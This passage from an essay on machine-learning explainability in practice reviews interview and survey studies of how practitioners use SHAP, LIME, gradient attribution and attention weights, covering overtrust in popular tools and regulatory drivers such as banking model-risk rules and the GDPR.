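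Suppose a model scores candidates by $3s + 2sl$, where $s$ is 1 if their skills match the job and $l$ is 1 if their location does. A candidate who matches on both gets a score of 5. If the method compares this candidate with someone who matches on neither and scores 0, it attributes 4 points to skills and 1 to location. If it compares them with someone who has the skills but lives elsewhere and scores 3, it attributes nothing to skills and 2 points to location.

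Both answers are correct because the questions are different. The LinkedIn team found no neutral candidate to use as a baseline for every search, so they chose a baseline for each search. A recruiter could also choose the baseline, to find out why one candidate ranked above another. Attention weights cannot show this because they describe one candidate at a time.

The presenters also warn that attributions ignore or average out interactions between features, and are useless for a model that checks whether a picture has an even number of black pixels. They add that the display matters as much as the method, which fits Carvallo and colleagues' later finding that doctors rated the same attention weights differently when shown as shading and as bars. As an example of what attribution can achieve, they describe a network that predicted diseases from chest X-rays, where Integrated Gradients highlighted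 a radiologist's marks on the image instead of the disease.

The tutorials and the interviews by Bhatt and colleagues are not independent of each other. Ankur Taly of Fiddler Labs helped develop Integrated Gradients, helped teach both tutorials and co-wrote the interview study. Fiddler also led the interviews with the 20 data scientists who were not yet using explanations. Fiddler's commercial interest in Shapley values does not make the findings wrong, but agreement between these sources is weaker evidence than agreement between unconnected groups would be.

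### Text specialists, five years later

Many of the models in these early studies processed tabular data, for which attention was an unusual choice, so practitioners who work with text are a better test. Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025) interviewed 15 of them between December 2023 and September 2024 for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*. The paper's list of participants has ten people from industry and five from universities, although the paper gives nine and six elsewhere. The participants' projects included detecting hate speech and misinformation, matching CVs to jobs, and accepting or rejecting insurance claims.

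| Method | Number who used it, out of 15 |
|---|---|
| SHAP | 8 |
| LIME | 7 |
| Gradient methods | 6 |
| Other, including attention | 3 |

Only one person, a researcher at a German university, mentioned attention. That answer is unclear, because Dhaini and colleagues record it as "attention-based methods like saliency scores", and saliency scores usually come from gradients. The other two methods in the last row were decision trees and explainable word embeddings. The people who mentioned these three methods also used SHAP or LIME.

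None of the ten people from industry named attention, but ten is too few to rule out some use. If one in four practitioners used it, a random sample of ten would include none of them only about 6 percent of the time. If one in ten used it, this would happen about 35 percent of the time. The result is good evidence that attention was not the standard method for explaining text models, but not that it had disappeared. The sample was also not random, because Dhaini and colleagues found the 94 people they approached through earlier research, referrals and online searches.

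Eleven of the 15 interviewees said that their methods did not meet their needs. Interviewees complained that explanations took too much computation and arrived too slowly, that the software was poorly maintained, and that there was no agreed way to judge an explanation. They also found the usual methods infeasible for large language models. Attention weights would have reduced the computation needed, but would not have helped anyone judge whether an explanation was right. Faithfulness was one of the main qualities the interviewees wanted, and the researcher who had used attention asked for an explanation that "actually reflects what the model does".

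The most recent survey covered 34 people who had explained models after training, of whom 24 worked in academia and only six in industry. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) conducted it to support their argument in *Position* that research on explanations needs clearer definitions and goals more than it needs new methods. Feature attribution was again the most common approach, with 24 users, but they used 16 different techniques, so no technique can have had more than nine users.

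Respondents could give several reasons for their choice of method:

| Reason | Number of people, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| Easy to implement or well documented | 18 |
| Popular | 16 |
| Backed by rigorous research and testing | 10 |
| Easy for the end user to work with | 8 |

Fewer than a third of the participants chose a method because of the research behind it, even though most participants were academics. Eight either did not check whether their explanations were faithful or assumed that they were. Fifteen compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility. A paper criticizing a method is unlikely to have much direct effect on people who choose and check methods this way, but it could affect them indirectly if the people who write software and tutorials read it.

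Moshkovitz and colleagues also used a language model to classify 617 papers on explanation from three leading machine learning conferences. Feature attribution was the main subject of 18 percent of the papers, whereas 71 percent of the people they surveyed used it. Another 31 percent of the papers were about concepts that a network represents internally. The classification is approximate, since the model's answers matched the researchers' for 88 percent of the 25 they checked. But the gap is large enough to suggest that practitioners were still using older methods while researchers had moved on to newer ones.

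They describe a long-standing dispute over whether attention counts as an explanation, and attribute it partly to faithfulness tests that measure different things.

### Too much trust in popular tools

Replacing attention with SHAP does not solve the problem of people trusting explanations too readily. Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied this in *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020) with 11 data scientists at a large technology company. They gave each participant a model trained on the US census records that Arık and Pfister had also used, and one of two explanation tools. One was the SHAP software package, and the other displayed a generalised additive model, whose score is a sum of separate curves, one for each input.

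The researchers had deliberately put errors in the data. For example, they changed the age of a tenth of the people with high incomes to 38, as if someone had filled in missing values with the average. The explanations then showed a sharp jump in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants noticed something was wrong. One saw that age 38 had the largest positive influence, did not know why, and concluded that it "makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems in the study, but rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

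Some participants trusted the tools because other people used them. One said of SHAP, "I guess this is a publicly available tool... must be doing something right."

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but they were about as confident that the explanations were reasonable and rated the model about as ready for use. Across both groups, about two thirds rated it favourably for deployment. Lai and Tan had found that random highlights increased trust among people recruited online, and the data scientists in this survey accepted explanations that were equally wrong.

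People who used the additive model read its charts more accurately than SHAP users read theirs, and they found the task less demanding. The additive model's curves are the model itself, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful to it.

*Machine Learning Explainability for External Stakeholders* (Bhatt, Andrus and colleagues, 2020) reports similar concerns from a workshop with 33 developers, designers, lawyers and policymakers. One participant said that data scientists had heard of explanation methods but were "clueless about how to use" them. Another doubted that feature attribution applied after training "reflects reality". The paper also cites research showing that developers can manipulate feature attributions to hide unfairness. An auditor who rejects a company's attention maps because they can be manipulated should therefore test the model itself before accepting the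 company's SHAP charts.

### What banks and regulators wanted

The practitioners Hong and colleagues interviewed gave compliance as one of their main reasons for wanting explanations, but only three of the 34 people in Moshkovitz and colleagues' survey gave it as a goal. This is probably because the first group worked at companies, several of them banks, while the second worked mostly at universities.

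Banking provides the clearest link between a rule and the use of explanations. The financial institutions in Bhatt and colleagues' interviews had to review every model internally before using it. They followed rules such as SR 11-7, US guidance on the risks of relying on models, which called for them to evaluate whether a model was conceptually sound, continue monitoring it, and compare its predictions with actual outcomes. Data scientists saw explanations as a way to examine conceptual soundness.

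They also wanted to know how much a small change in the input would alter the output, since an unexpectedly large effect can be a sign of an unstable model. Gradients or rerunning the model on altered data can measure this, but attention weights cannot.

European data protection law is less specific. Bhatt and colleagues cite Articles 13 to 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which give people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. The AAAI slides instead cite Article 22, which they describe as giving people a right to demand an explanation. Neither description specifies a method, so a company could try to comply by providing an attention map.

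The slides also state that US fair lending laws require lenders to be able to explain their credit decisions, and they present Fiddler's Shapley values as a way to do so. The practitioners Dhaini and colleagues interviewed said that the requirements of a newer law, the EU's AI Act, were hard to identify and interpret.

### Why practitioners rarely mention attention

One reason is that many of the models companies use for tables consist of decision trees, which have no attention weights. LinkedIn used boosted trees alongside neural networks to rank candidates, and Kaur and colleagues chose boosted trees for their SHAP experiment partly because such trees were so widely used. This cannot explain the results for text, where the companies that moderated reviews and posts used gradients, and the text specialists of 2023 and 2024 used SHAP and LIME.

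Convenience is a better explanation for those cases. SHAP and LIME need only a model's inputs and outputs, so a company can use the same software for a decision tree and a neural network and compare the results. To use a transformer's attention weights, someone must also choose a layer and a head, or a way of averaging over them. Popular methods then attract more users because they are popular. Nearly half of the people in the 2026 survey chose a method partly for that reason, and Kaur and colleagues' participants took popularity as a sign of quality.

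Limited access to models has become another obstacle. A company that uses a language model through an online service usually receives text and perhaps some probabilities, but no attention weights or gradients. It could still use SHAP and LIME in principle, but they require running the model many times for each explanation. Eight of the 34 people in the 2026 survey used explanations based on language models. Limited access cannot be the reason for the pattern in 2020, though, because companies such as LinkedIn were explaining models they had built themselves.

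The critique of attention may also have discouraged some practitioners, but there is little sign that it caused the pattern. Feature attribution was already well established in companies less than a year after the dispute began, and some had built products around it. If attention had been the usual method before then, companies would have had to switch very quickly. More likely, attention was mainly a research practice, and the critique addressed a method most of these companies had never relied on. Interviewers could test this by asking practitioners whether they had considered attention weights and, if so, why they decided against them.

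Interviews about explanation methods may also miss some uses of attention. The Temporal Fusion Transformer and TabNet produce attention weights as part of their normal operation. An analyst who uses one of them to forecast sales might look at the weights to see which past weeks or columns mattered, without thinking of this as an explanation method. Bhatt and colleagues asked about explanations based on features, training examples, alternative inputs and written language, and such an analyst might have answered that the company used none of them.
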